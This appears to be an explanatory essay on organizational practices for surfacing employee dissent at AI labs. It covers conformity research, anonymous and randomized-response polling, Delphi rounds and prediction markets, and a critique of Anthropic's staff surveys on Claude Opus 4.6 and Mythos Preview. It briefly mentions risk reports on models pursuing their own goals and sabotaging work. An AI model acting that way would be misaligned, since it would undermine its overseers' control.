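# Organizational practices for preserving internal dissent against an AI lab's house view

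## Why disagreement with a lab's house view goes unspoken

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable artificial intelligence models. Its leaders must judge how dangerous those models are, which precautions to take, and whether the company should be building them at all. Outsiders see only part of the evidence behind these judgments, so much of the checking falls to employees. Some of them will disagree with their leaders' conclusions. Whether anyone hears them depends partly on how the company is run, and many kinds of organizations have tried to help through anonymous polls, appointed critics, exercises in imagining that a plan has failed, and formal channels for objections.

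A lab's house view is the position on AI risk and strategy that its leadership states and expects its staff to work from. One example appears in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, opens with an argument against pausing alone. According to the policy, the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe as a result. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates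 the plans it expects to carry out regardless of competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

A reasonable employee could doubt this on several points. A pause by a leading company might give governments a reason to act, and the company's own releases might push its rivals to go faster. Anthropic notes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, so nobody can settle the matter from the record. An employee who objects is therefore setting their judgment against the company's, which is harder than reporting that the company has broken its own rules.

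Dissent is authentic when the person voicing it believes it, and assigned when someone has been told to argue it, whatever they believe. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied minority opinion for decades, says in an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that the two have different effects even when the information is the same, because nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. If she is right, a lab has reason to care what happens to authentic dissent.

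### One person against the room

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one real subject among six to eight people who were secretly working for him. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. The correct answer was obvious, but on certain trials the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The subject spoke next to last, after hearing most of them. Franzen and Mader report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 subjects answered incorrectly on 36.8% of those trials. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, by Bond and Smith, which found an average error rate of 25%.

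In 2021, Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's conformity experiment with 210 people from the University of Bern campus, adding two variations that make it more like a workplace. In the basic version, subjects made errors on 33% of the critical trials. Paying them one Swiss franc for each right answer lowered the rate to 25%, so the payment reduced conformity but didn't eliminate it. In the other variation, subjects answered five political questions after the confederates had all said yes or all said no. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said yes after a unanimous yes, compared with 29% after a unanimous no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

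Political opinions are closer to a house view than judgments of line length are. But Franzen and Mader point out that their political statements were moderate and that the subjects may have given them little thought, whereas people at an AI lab have presumably thought about AI risk a great deal. The subjects were also students sitting among strangers, so the experiment doesn't show whether dissent is easier or harder among friends.

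The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to speak up when the stakes are higher. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader review, 90 participants did eyewitness identification tasks, some of them for a reward. The reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but *raised* it when the task was hard. The sample was small, and other studies of incentives have had varying results. Still, the result makes sense, because a person who badly wants to be right about a very hard question, such as how dangerous an unbuilt AI system would be, has good reason to rely on what others think.

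However, people don't always follow the majority. About a quarter of Asch's participants never conformed on any critical trial, and a British replication in 1980 found almost no conformity, according to Simply Psychology's research summary *Asch Conformity Experiment*. Recent replications have supported Asch's findings. The entry *Studies of independence and conformity* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the Bern experiment and one in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where participants followed the majority on 35.4% of critical trials.

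In a variation of the experiment where one confederate disagreed with the rest, conformity fell by about 80%, Simply Psychology reports. Nemeth told Schlitz that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that a challenger liberates other people even when the challenger is wrong. The first employee to voice a doubt about the house view therefore makes it easier for others to voice theirs, and a lab where nobody goes first can look far more united than it is.

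The majority also loses something when a minority keeps quiet. Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues (1990), in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information*, played lists of words to 66 undergraduates in groups of four and told most of them which category of word the members of their group had noticed first. Later the students heard the words again and wrote down all they could remember. Those told three times that one member of their group had noticed a different category first recalled 60% of the words, compared with 39% for those told three times that a majority of three had done so and 48% for a control group given no such feedback. Being told only once made no significant difference. Nemeth's explanation is that a persistent minority gets people to consider an issue from several sides, whereas a majority draws them toward its own. Remembering words is very different from assessing catastrophic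 risk, but the result suggests that raising a dissenting view once at a staff meeting won't achieve much.

### Groupthink, a weaker explanation than its fame suggests

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed groupthink in 1972 to explain fiascoes such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) describes his theory as a causal chain. It begins with a close-knit group that has a directive leader, has little contact with outside experts, searches little for information, and is under stress with little hope of finding a better option than the leader's. The members then put agreement first. They feel invulnerable, rationalize together, take their own morality for granted, stereotype outsiders and censor themselves, and some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. As a result, the group neglects alternatives,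 doesn't examine the risks of its preferred option, and makes bad decisions.

The evidence for groupthink is limited, which is a reason to be careful about applying the description to AI labs, however easily it seems to fit. Turner and Pratkanis found that researchers had carried out fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years, and that none supported the full set of links from conditions to symptoms to faulty decisions. In the laboratory, how much group members liked one another had little effect, and few experiments produced the bad decisions that are supposed to characterize groupthink. Aldag and Fuller had already objected in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that others generalized widely from Janis's small, restricted sample. Even Esser, in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), cites a review by Park in which most studies reported only partial support.

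Experiments support only a modest part of the groupthink theory. They found that directive leaders narrow discussion, but didn't show that this leads to worse decisions. A lab's warmth and common purpose therefore don't prove that its judgment has gone wrong, and outsiders have little basis for diagnosing groupthink. There is better reason to worry about a chief executive who announces the conclusion before the meeting starts.

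### What employees expect to happen if they speak

Employees have more to lose by disagreeing than Asch's subjects, who risked a moment of awkwardness, and they have years to learn what is safe to say. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They treat it as a property of the whole organization, not just the timidity of individual employees.

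*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account of the theory, starts with managers' fears and beliefs. Many managers fear criticism from below. Many also assume that employees are self-interested, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers ask for little feedback and explain away what they get, for example by calling an objection to a change "resistance to change". Employees also draw lessons from each other's experiences. When someone disagrees in public and later misses a promotion, for instance, word spreads that the disagreement was the reason, whether or not it was. Employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and management may take their silence for consensus.

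That last step should worry a lab most, because leaders who want to know whether the house view is sound may well look at how few of their own experts object to it and treat the small number as evidence in its favor.

Morrison and Milliken's account is a theory, but interviews give some idea of how employees reason. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked full time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries while taking part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise with a boss an issue they thought important. Twenty-six of those 34 indicated that colleagues knew about the issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Some could talk freely about their own projects but not about the organization at large. Of the whole sample, 22.5% said they kept quiet about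 disagreeing with company policies, decisions or a boss's position.

Respondents could give more than one reason for staying silent. The most common, at 30%, was fear of getting a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Another 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, and 25% felt that speaking up would change nothing. Retaliation, meaning a lost job or promotion, came fourth at 22.5%, and 20% didn't want to harm someone else. The order matters when designing a remedy, because a rule against retaliation does nothing for an employee who expects her colleagues to stop confiding in her, or for one who thinks speaking up is pointless.

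The interviews are better evidence of what people fear about speaking up at work than of how many people have those fears. Because the forty interviewees were volunteers who answered an invitation to talk about the subject, the interviews can't establish how common silence is, in AI or anywhere else.

### Facts that only one person holds

Even an employee who isn't afraid to disagree may know something that would overturn the group's conclusion and never mention it, because the topic never comes up.

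*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed how this happens in groups of four students choosing the best of three candidates for student body president. The researchers designed Candidate A to be the strongest. His full profile had eight positive points, against four each for B and C, and all three had four negative points. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative points but only two of his positive ones, a different two for each person. These groups could still have assembled A's complete profile by sharing what they had read, and the researchers had warned them that other members' information might differ from theirs.

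Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. Talking didn't help. In one version of the scattered condition, 25% of the students preferred A before the discussion and 20% preferred it afterward.

Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to two biases in what people mention. People bring up points that favor what they already prefer, and a fact that many people know has more chances to come up than a fact that one person knows. Suppose each person in a group of four who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. The fact then has a 30% chance of coming up if one person knows it and about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) if all four do.

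Two details of the experiment suggest that lively debate may not bring out the truth. The seven scattered groups that chose A all had at least two members who favored him from the start. Stasser and Titus also ran a version in which they split the members between B and C, hoping the conflict would bring out more information, but those groups did no better. A lab's staff can likewise argue hard over which safeguard to adopt without reaching an option that nobody favored at the outset.

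Later work supports the main finding. *Quality of group decisions by board members* recounts a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which concluded that groups often fail to share members' specialist information and tend to stick with whatever most members preferred beforehand. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They found that only the amount of *unshared* information discussed affected the quality of the decision. One result is encouraging for workplaces. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve, and when the critical clues were scattered among members, groups containing people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers.

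### What may be different about AI labs

The participants in these studies were all students or employees in other industries, so applying the results to an AI lab is an inference. How reliable that inference is depends on which feature of a lab is in question.

Among the conditions that may keep disagreement unspoken, secrecy is the best documented. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt internal compartmentalization, which limits what each person or system can reach, once models become capable enough. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for, among other things, concerning behavior by insiders. There are good reasons for these security measures. Their effect on dissent is conjecture, though it follows closely from the research. Compartmentalization would increase the number of facts that only one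 team knows, and employees who know that AI searches the logs may hesitate to write down their doubts.

The house view itself reflects a sense of shared mission. Its argument against pausing unilaterally contrasts "responsible developers" with those whose protections are weakest, and it gives Anthropic a reason to continue only if Anthropic is one of the responsible developers. An employee who attacks the argument can easily seem to be attacking her colleagues' reason for coming to work. Finding out whether people at the company feel this would take research, because the text of a policy can't show it.

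The general idea that recruiting like-minded people discourages dissent has some support, but its application to labs is inferred. In the interview with Schlitz, Nemeth gives the example of the American cabinet, whose members may differ in sex and race but are chosen for loyalty and a similar ideology. Morrison and Milliken argue that similar people talk to each other more and so settle more firmly on a shared belief about what is safe to say. A lab that attracts applicants through its published views on AI risk could therefore hire fewer doubters, and those it does hire could feel more alone.

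Equity is the least studied of the four factors here. Employees who own shares gain when the company grows, so a house view that justifies continued building is worth money to them. The experiments with incentives don't cover this case, because Franzen and Mader paid people for being right, while shareholders gain if the company does well, even if its view of the risk is wrong.

Some features of labs may make disagreement easier to voice. A researcher whom competitors would readily hire has less to fear from a manager than a junior consultant does, but if that researcher resigns over the house view, the lab loses an internal critic. A lab that publishes its reasoning also gives doubters a specific text to criticize.

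### Four jobs for a practice

Since silence has several causes, no single remedy will deal with all of them. A practice for preserving dissent can do four different jobs.

When people at a lab have doubts and each believes that nobody else does, the lab should look for the dissent that already exists. An anonymous poll is the obvious tool because nobody has to go first.

A poll that finds no disagreement means very little if people haven't formed doubts, or if the relevant facts are scattered among people who don't see their importance. Someone then has to come up with the objections. Three practices are meant to do this. In devil's advocacy, the organization appoints a critic before it adopts a proposal. In a premortem, a team is told to assume its plan has failed, and each member writes down why. A red team is a group whose job is to find faults in a plan, an argument or a system.

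Getting dissent to the people who decide takes more than a survey. A quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed kept quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing. Another survey won't persuade them otherwise, but a dissent channel might, since it is a formal route that obliges someone to read or answer a disagreement.

The remaining task is to protect dissenters. Rules can forbid firing them, but are much less effective at preventing people from labeling them troublemakers or no longer inviting them to things, which the interviewees mentioned more often than dismissal.

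Doing one of these jobs well can still leave the others undone. For example, a poll might show that a third of staff reject the argument against pausing unilaterally, and leadership could thank everyone for their candor and carry on as before.

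## Polling staff anonymously on their risk estimates

In an anonymous poll, employees state privately how likely they think some outcome is, and the company circulates the answers without names. That removes most of the pressure that Asch's subjects felt, and it costs little. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, partly because they can address questions that are hard to study in other ways. METR considers their worst flaw to be that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is a very complex question of this kind, so a lab has to design its poll carefully to learn anything from it.

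### Designing the poll

The question should name an event and a date, as in "What is the probability that AI systems kill at least a million people by the end of 2035?" If a company instead asks whether it is "managing risk responsibly", most employees will say yes, and their answers will reveal little about what they expect to happen.

The question must also specify whose risk it means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes the marginal risk that the company's own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems from the absolute risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. An employee could put the absolute risk at 20% and the marginal risk near zero. If the question doesn't specify which risk to estimate, two people who agree completely may give very different answers.

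A survey needs a separate question to measure disagreement about strategy. At Anthropic, it could ask whether a year-long pause by the company alone would raise the risk of catastrophe, lower it, or leave it about the same. Respondents could also guess what share of their colleagues would choose "lower it". If 30% of staff choose that answer but the average guess is 10%, staff are underestimating how many of their colleagues doubt the company's strategy. Publishing both figures together would let the doubters see how many others agree with them.

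A poll on strategy should go to the whole staff, because anyone at a lab can have a view about a pause. A poll on whether a model could do a particular job should go to people who have used the model, since only they can judge. Nonresponse can skew either poll. If 60% of staff respond and 10% of them think the company should stop, but 30% of those who didn't respond think so, the true share is 18% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%), nearly twice the poll result. Employees who distrust the promise of anonymity are among the least likely to respond, so a low response rate is a warning sign.

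The answer scale has to distinguish between small probabilities. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance call for different precautions, but a scale in steps of ten percentage points would record them as the same answer. Respondents could write in any percentage or choose among bands that each cover a factor of ten, such as 0.1% to 1%.

Before anyone answers, the company should commit to rules for who will see the results and in how much detail, how blank answers will count, and, if the poll feeds into a decision, which result would change that decision. Managers who settle these points after seeing the answers can choose whichever accurate summary they find most comfortable.

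### Why the spread matters as much as the median

A leader who sees only the median of a staff poll can miss a large dissenting minority. Suppose two labs have 100 employees each. At one, all 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. At the other, 75 say 5% and 25 say 40%. The median is 5% at both, but at the second lab the mean is nearly 14%, and a quarter of the staff think catastrophe is eight times as likely as their colleagues do.

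Those 25 may be wrong, but if they all work on the team that tested the latest model, they probably know something the other 75 don't, like the students with unshared facts in Stasser and Titus's experiment. Someone who sees only the median has no reason to ask them about it.

Anthropic asked its staff how much its model Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. The model's system card, a document on its capabilities and safety, reports estimates from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152% (Anthropic, 2026). A 30% gain means doing 1.3 times as much work as before, and a 700% gain means doing eight times as much. If the high estimates are accurate for some kinds of research, AI could automate those kinds much sooner than one would expect from the median.

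A wide spread of estimates can also have more mundane causes, such as staff reading the question differently. Asking them to explain each number in a sentence helps tell the causes apart.

### Keeping a small group anonymous

A small poll can identify respondents even without names. If a form asks for team, seniority and years at the company, the combination will often fit only one person. The usual remedy is to report no group smaller than some minimum, such as ten people, but readers can sometimes work out a smaller group's answers by subtraction. If a lab reports that 13 of its 40 safety staff favor a pause and, elsewhere, that 9 of the 36 outside the evaluations team do, readers can infer that all four evaluators favor one. Colleagues can also recognize each other's style and pet subjects in written comments, so someone outside the company should paraphrase the comments before managers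 read them.

Who holds the raw answers also matters, because a poll is anonymous only if nobody can connect an answer to a person. If someone can but promises not to, the poll is confidential, and employees may not believe the promise, especially if they answer on a work laptop at a company that uses AI to search its logs.

A method called randomized response protects people even from whoever holds the raw data. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for surveys on subjects that people tend to lie about. In one simple version, each respondent privately uses a random device, such as a spinner. With probability *p* it tells them to answer a yes-or-no question truthfully, and otherwise it tells them to say yes or no at random, with equal chances. A yes from any one person could then be the spinner's doing. The company can still estimate the overall share,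 because it knows how many random answers to expect. If the true share of yes is π, the expected share of recorded yes answers is *p*π + (1 − *p*)/2. Rearranging gives the estimate:

π = (observed yes − (1 − *p*)/2) / *p*

Suppose 200 employees answer whether the company should pause. Each recorded answer is truthful with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise a random yes or no with equal odds. If 30% of the recorded answers are yes, random answers account for about 12.5 of those percentage points. The estimated share of employees who favor a pause is (0.30 − 0.125)/0.75, or about 23%. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/200)/0.75, or about 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 32%. A direct poll that got honest answers from the same 200 people would have a standard error of 3 points. The randomized poll would need about twice as many respondents to be as precise.

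The protection is only partial. In this example, a manager who sees that an employee's recorded answer is yes should raise the estimated chance that she really favors a pause from 23% to 68%. Lowering *p* to 0.5 reduces the 68% to 48%, but raises the standard error to about 7 points. For a team of 16 with *p* at 0.75, the standard error would be about 15 points, too large for the estimate to be of much use. The method therefore suits a company-wide poll but does little for small groups, where anonymity is hardest to protect.

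Randomized response also depends on people following the instructions, and they often don't. *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which the technique could produce lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions, and sometimes negative ones. Respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission. An employee who is happy with the house view may likewise refuse to answer "yes, we should pause" when a spinner tells her to.

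### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The best-documented staff survey at an AI lab asked what a model could do, which was one input to the company's view of the risk. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If it could, Anthropic would have to describe the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

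Anthropic based its determination primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff, because the model passed most of the automated tests and they had become little help. In one test, the model sped up a piece of code 427-fold using an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup.

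Anthropic asked staff whether improvements to scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their area within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on power users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged the drawback that people who have used a model less have less informed opinions about it.

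Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five individually. By its account, several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company concluded that all five had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

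Anthropic disclosed all of this in the system card. It also wrote that its case for ruling out the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model, and it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as crossing the threshold would have required. Those were reasonable precautions. But the February Risk Report, which the company uses to assess its overall risk, omits the initial split and states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Readers who didn't follow the report's reference to the system card would not have learned that five of the 16 participants had first answered differently.

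The survey also wasn't anonymous, since the follow-ups required someone at Anthropic to know who had given which answer. That may do little harm when the question is about a model's skills. But when the question is about the house view, employees have a good reason to withhold an unwelcome answer if they expect the company to message them about it.

### METR's criticisms

That spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) closely examined the survey from outside the company, though Anthropic could veto the review's publication. METR had seen the list of questions and summaries of the follow-ups.

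One of its more serious objections was that the lowest option on the key question, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the published result would have been the same. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had asked its employees the wrong question. He argued that a company can show a model is below a threshold only by ruling out that it's above, and an employee who puts the chance at 10% hasn't ruled it out. He also wondered how many yes answers would have changed Anthropic's decision. The company had set no number in advance, though it said it would expect many yes answers for a model that had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz still thought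 releasing the model was the right decision.

METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet estimated afterward that the tools had made them 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff also overrated AI, a survey in which most of them called the model inadequate is more reassuring than it looks. But for the key question, staff had to forecast what a model could do with better tools. METR was especially skeptical of such forecasts from people who had spent little time with the model, and nobody knows whether they tend to be too high or too low.

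METR considered the survey's framing a smaller problem. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of safeguards at stake, and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs on whether to rule that level out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could tell which answer the company expected, and METR recommended more neutral wording.

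METR was concerned about the selective follow-up for a similar reason, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form to give an answer that implies low risk. Mowshowitz suspected the five respondents might have learned how important it was not to say yes. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had read only summaries.

Even a gentle follow-up distorts the count if it goes only to people who gave one of the two answers. Suppose 4 of 16 people believe a model qualifies, and a quarter of each camp misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The first count is six yes and ten no. If the company then checks only the yes answers, three people correct themselves and the yes count falls to three, which misses the believer who ticked no by mistake. Checking all 16 answers would have given the correct count of four.

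Anthropic also miscounted a missing response as a negative one, according to the summary of METR's original review (METR, 2026). Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, even when contacted, because that person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought an accurate report would say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one didn't directly answer. The Risk Report also left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements staff were asked to imagine, which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to correct both errors and removed its criticisms of them from an updated version of the review.

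METR also listed the sample size as a minor issue. If a share *q* of all relevant staff would say yes, the chance that none of 16 randomly chosen people does is (1 − *q*)¹⁶. That falls to 5% when *q* is about 17%, so zero of 16 is compatible with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing, at 95% confidence. Excluding the person who didn't answer raises the bound to 18%. The first answers, in which 5 of 16 said yes, give a best estimate of 31%, with an interval from roughly 11% to 59%.

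These figures estimate the share of employees who would say yes, not the probability that the model could replace a researcher. They also assume a random sample, but Anthropic chose its respondents to cover different kinds of work. Anthropic has separately polled 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude, so a larger survey is feasible. If that many respondents all said no, the upper bound would fall to about 2%.

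Better answers still wouldn't have settled the larger issue because, as METR points out, AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would likely have disagreed based on the Risk Report's evidence alone. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the model, but its survey gave outsiders little reason to believe its conclusion, and a survey run the same way could just as easily support a mistaken one.

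### The Mythos Preview survey and its successors

Two months later Anthropic ran a similar survey on a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that one of 18 participants thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after clarifying conversations, as the February numbers had, but it didn't hold any this time.

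| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16 | 18 |
| Thought it was already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it likely (Opus 4.6) or a 50% chance (Mythos Preview) within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Respondents contacted afterward | 5 | None |
| Result Anthropic reported | 0 of 16 | First answers, as above |

Anthropic improved its process by publishing staff's first answers without talking anyone out of them. METR had sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on March 25, two weeks before the new system card came out, but Anthropic doesn't say why it made the change.

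About 31% of respondents initially gave a worrying answer for Opus 4.6 and about 28% did for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic describes the newer model as a striking leap. Perhaps the leap wasn't in the skills that make a good junior researcher. The respondents or the wording may also have differed, and with fewer than 20 people in each survey, chance alone could hide a large change. A company can't rely on a survey to warn that a threshold is near if it gives similar results for two very different models.

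The survey had become less important by then. Version 3 of the policy had replaced the old threshold with a broader one. To meet it, a model would have to be able to substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. Staff are poorly placed to judge that speedup. A researcher can say how much faster she works, but Anthropic notes that doubling everyone's productivity would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic kept a threshold for dramatic acceleration in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5.

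For Mythos Preview, Anthropic based its determination mainly on its experience of using the model at work. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy, judged that the model wasn't close to replacing Anthropic's researchers after talking with employees and observing their research. Anthropic calls this judgment informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to others. The officer may well learn more from those conversations than from 18 forms, but employees have to be willing to speak up in them, and the interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggest that some won't.

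An outside reviewer can catch some of what a company's own summary leaves out, as METR did with the missing sixteenth answer. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again covers automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic briefs on risk decisions alongside its board, had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so when thezvi published his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

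### Repeating the poll and scoring it

A single poll can't show whether opinion is changing, and repeated polls can mislead if the staff changes between them. In a lab of 100 where 20 employees put the risk at 40% and 80 put it at 5%, the mean is 12%. If ten of the employees who said 40% resign and ten recruits who say 5% replace them, the mean drops to 8.5% although nobody has changed their mind. Leaders could easily mistake that drop for evidence that their arguments are persuading staff.

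If each respondent invents a code that only they know and enters it in every poll, the lab can tell whether results shifted because people changed their minds or because staff joined and left. It can compare the same people's answers across polls and see how those who left had answered. But each poll adds to the linked answers, which makes it easier to work out who someone is.

The codes also make it possible to score forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An employee who gives 20% to an event that then occurs scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who gives it 70% scores 0.09. Averaging the scores over many questions shows whose estimates deserve more weight, and whether people who disagree with the house view tend to be right on questions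 whose outcomes can be observed.

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe in time to use the result. A poll should therefore also include questions that will be settled within months, such as whether outside testers will find a serious flaw in a certain safeguard by June. Skill at these questions is only indirect evidence of skill at judging long-run danger, but it's better evidence than seniority or confidence. Anthropic's question about replacing a researcher was hard to score for a different reason. It was about what someone could turn the model into within three months, so the answer would stay unknown if nobody tried.

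### Delphi rounds and prediction markets

A one-off poll records what people think before they hear each other's reasons. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, adds an exchange of reasons without a meeting. A coordinator collects estimates and short explanations, then sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median, the range and the main arguments. Each person can revise their estimate, and the coordinator repeats the process until the estimates stop changing much.

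Dalkey and Helmer describe an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest first estimate was a hundred times the lowest, but the highest final estimate was about twice the lowest.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but later studies were fairly encouraging. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi beat a simple average of individual estimates, two in which it did worse and two ties. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. But in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), Woudenberg argued that Delphi's consensus comes largely from the same pressure to conform that spoils meetings.

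A respondent who learns that the median is 5% knows what the majority thinks, much as Asch's subjects did, and may feel pressure to conform even though the poll is anonymous. This is a serious worry for a lab trying to preserve dissent. The coordinator can reduce the pressure by sending back only the arguments in the first round, without the median. The lab should also keep the first estimates and publish them beside the last ones. If three people out of fifty still say 40% after reading everyone's reasons, it is worth investigating why they haven't moved, and leadership should receive their explanations in full.

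Anthropic's follow-up resembled Delphi in that people reconsidered their answers. But only the five employees on one side had to, and there is no indication that the other eleven ever saw their reasons.

In a prediction market, people back their estimates with bets. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. An employee who thinks 50% is closer can profit by buying, which pushes up the price. She doesn't have to persuade anyone or explain herself, and the system can hide who is trading.

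In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets inside Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials conglomerate. The markets improved on the forecasts of the companies' experts, cutting the mean squared error by up to 25%, even though such markets have few traders and small prizes and could reasonably be expected to do badly. Because that measure squares each error, the typical error shrank by at most about 13%, which is a useful but modest gain.

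The most notable bias was optimism at Google, where traders overrated the chances of outcomes good for the company. An earlier paper on Google's markets by the same two economists and Justin Wolfers, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that optimism grew on days after the share price rose. It also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike. All three findings should concern an AI lab, where many employees are new and hold equity, and where teams share rooms and ideas. However, the biases at the three companies generally shrank over time, partly because experienced traders bet against them.

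Prediction markets are poorly suited to estimating catastrophic risk. An employee who bets on a catastrophe and wins may not survive to collect, so the price will be too low whatever people believe. Markets work better for near-term events that bear on the house view, such as whether the next model will need stronger safeguards by a certain date. Even then, the price combines everyone's opinions into one number. If a quarter of traders think a danger is much greater than the price implies but have run out of money to bet, the price won't show their disagreement. A lab that wants to find its dissenters is better off starting with a poll, then running Delphi rounds on the questions where answers differ most.

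### No published poll on catastrophe itself

No AI lab appears to have published a poll of its staff on the probability that AI, or the lab's own models, will cause a catastrophe. Labs may run such polls privately, and they would have reasons to keep the results secret. A leaked finding that a tenth of the staff expect disaster would make headlines, and a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote it in court.

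Anthropic's February Risk Report gives its judgments of catastrophic risk in words, ranging from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Two employees who accept the same phrase may have very different probabilities in mind. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the danger from automated research. Without a distribution of staff estimates, outsiders can't tell whether those estimates differ by a factor of two or a hundred.

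## Assigning someone to argue the other side

When a poll finds few doubts about the house view, it may be because nobody has worked out the best case against it. Leadership may then have to appoint someone to make that case.

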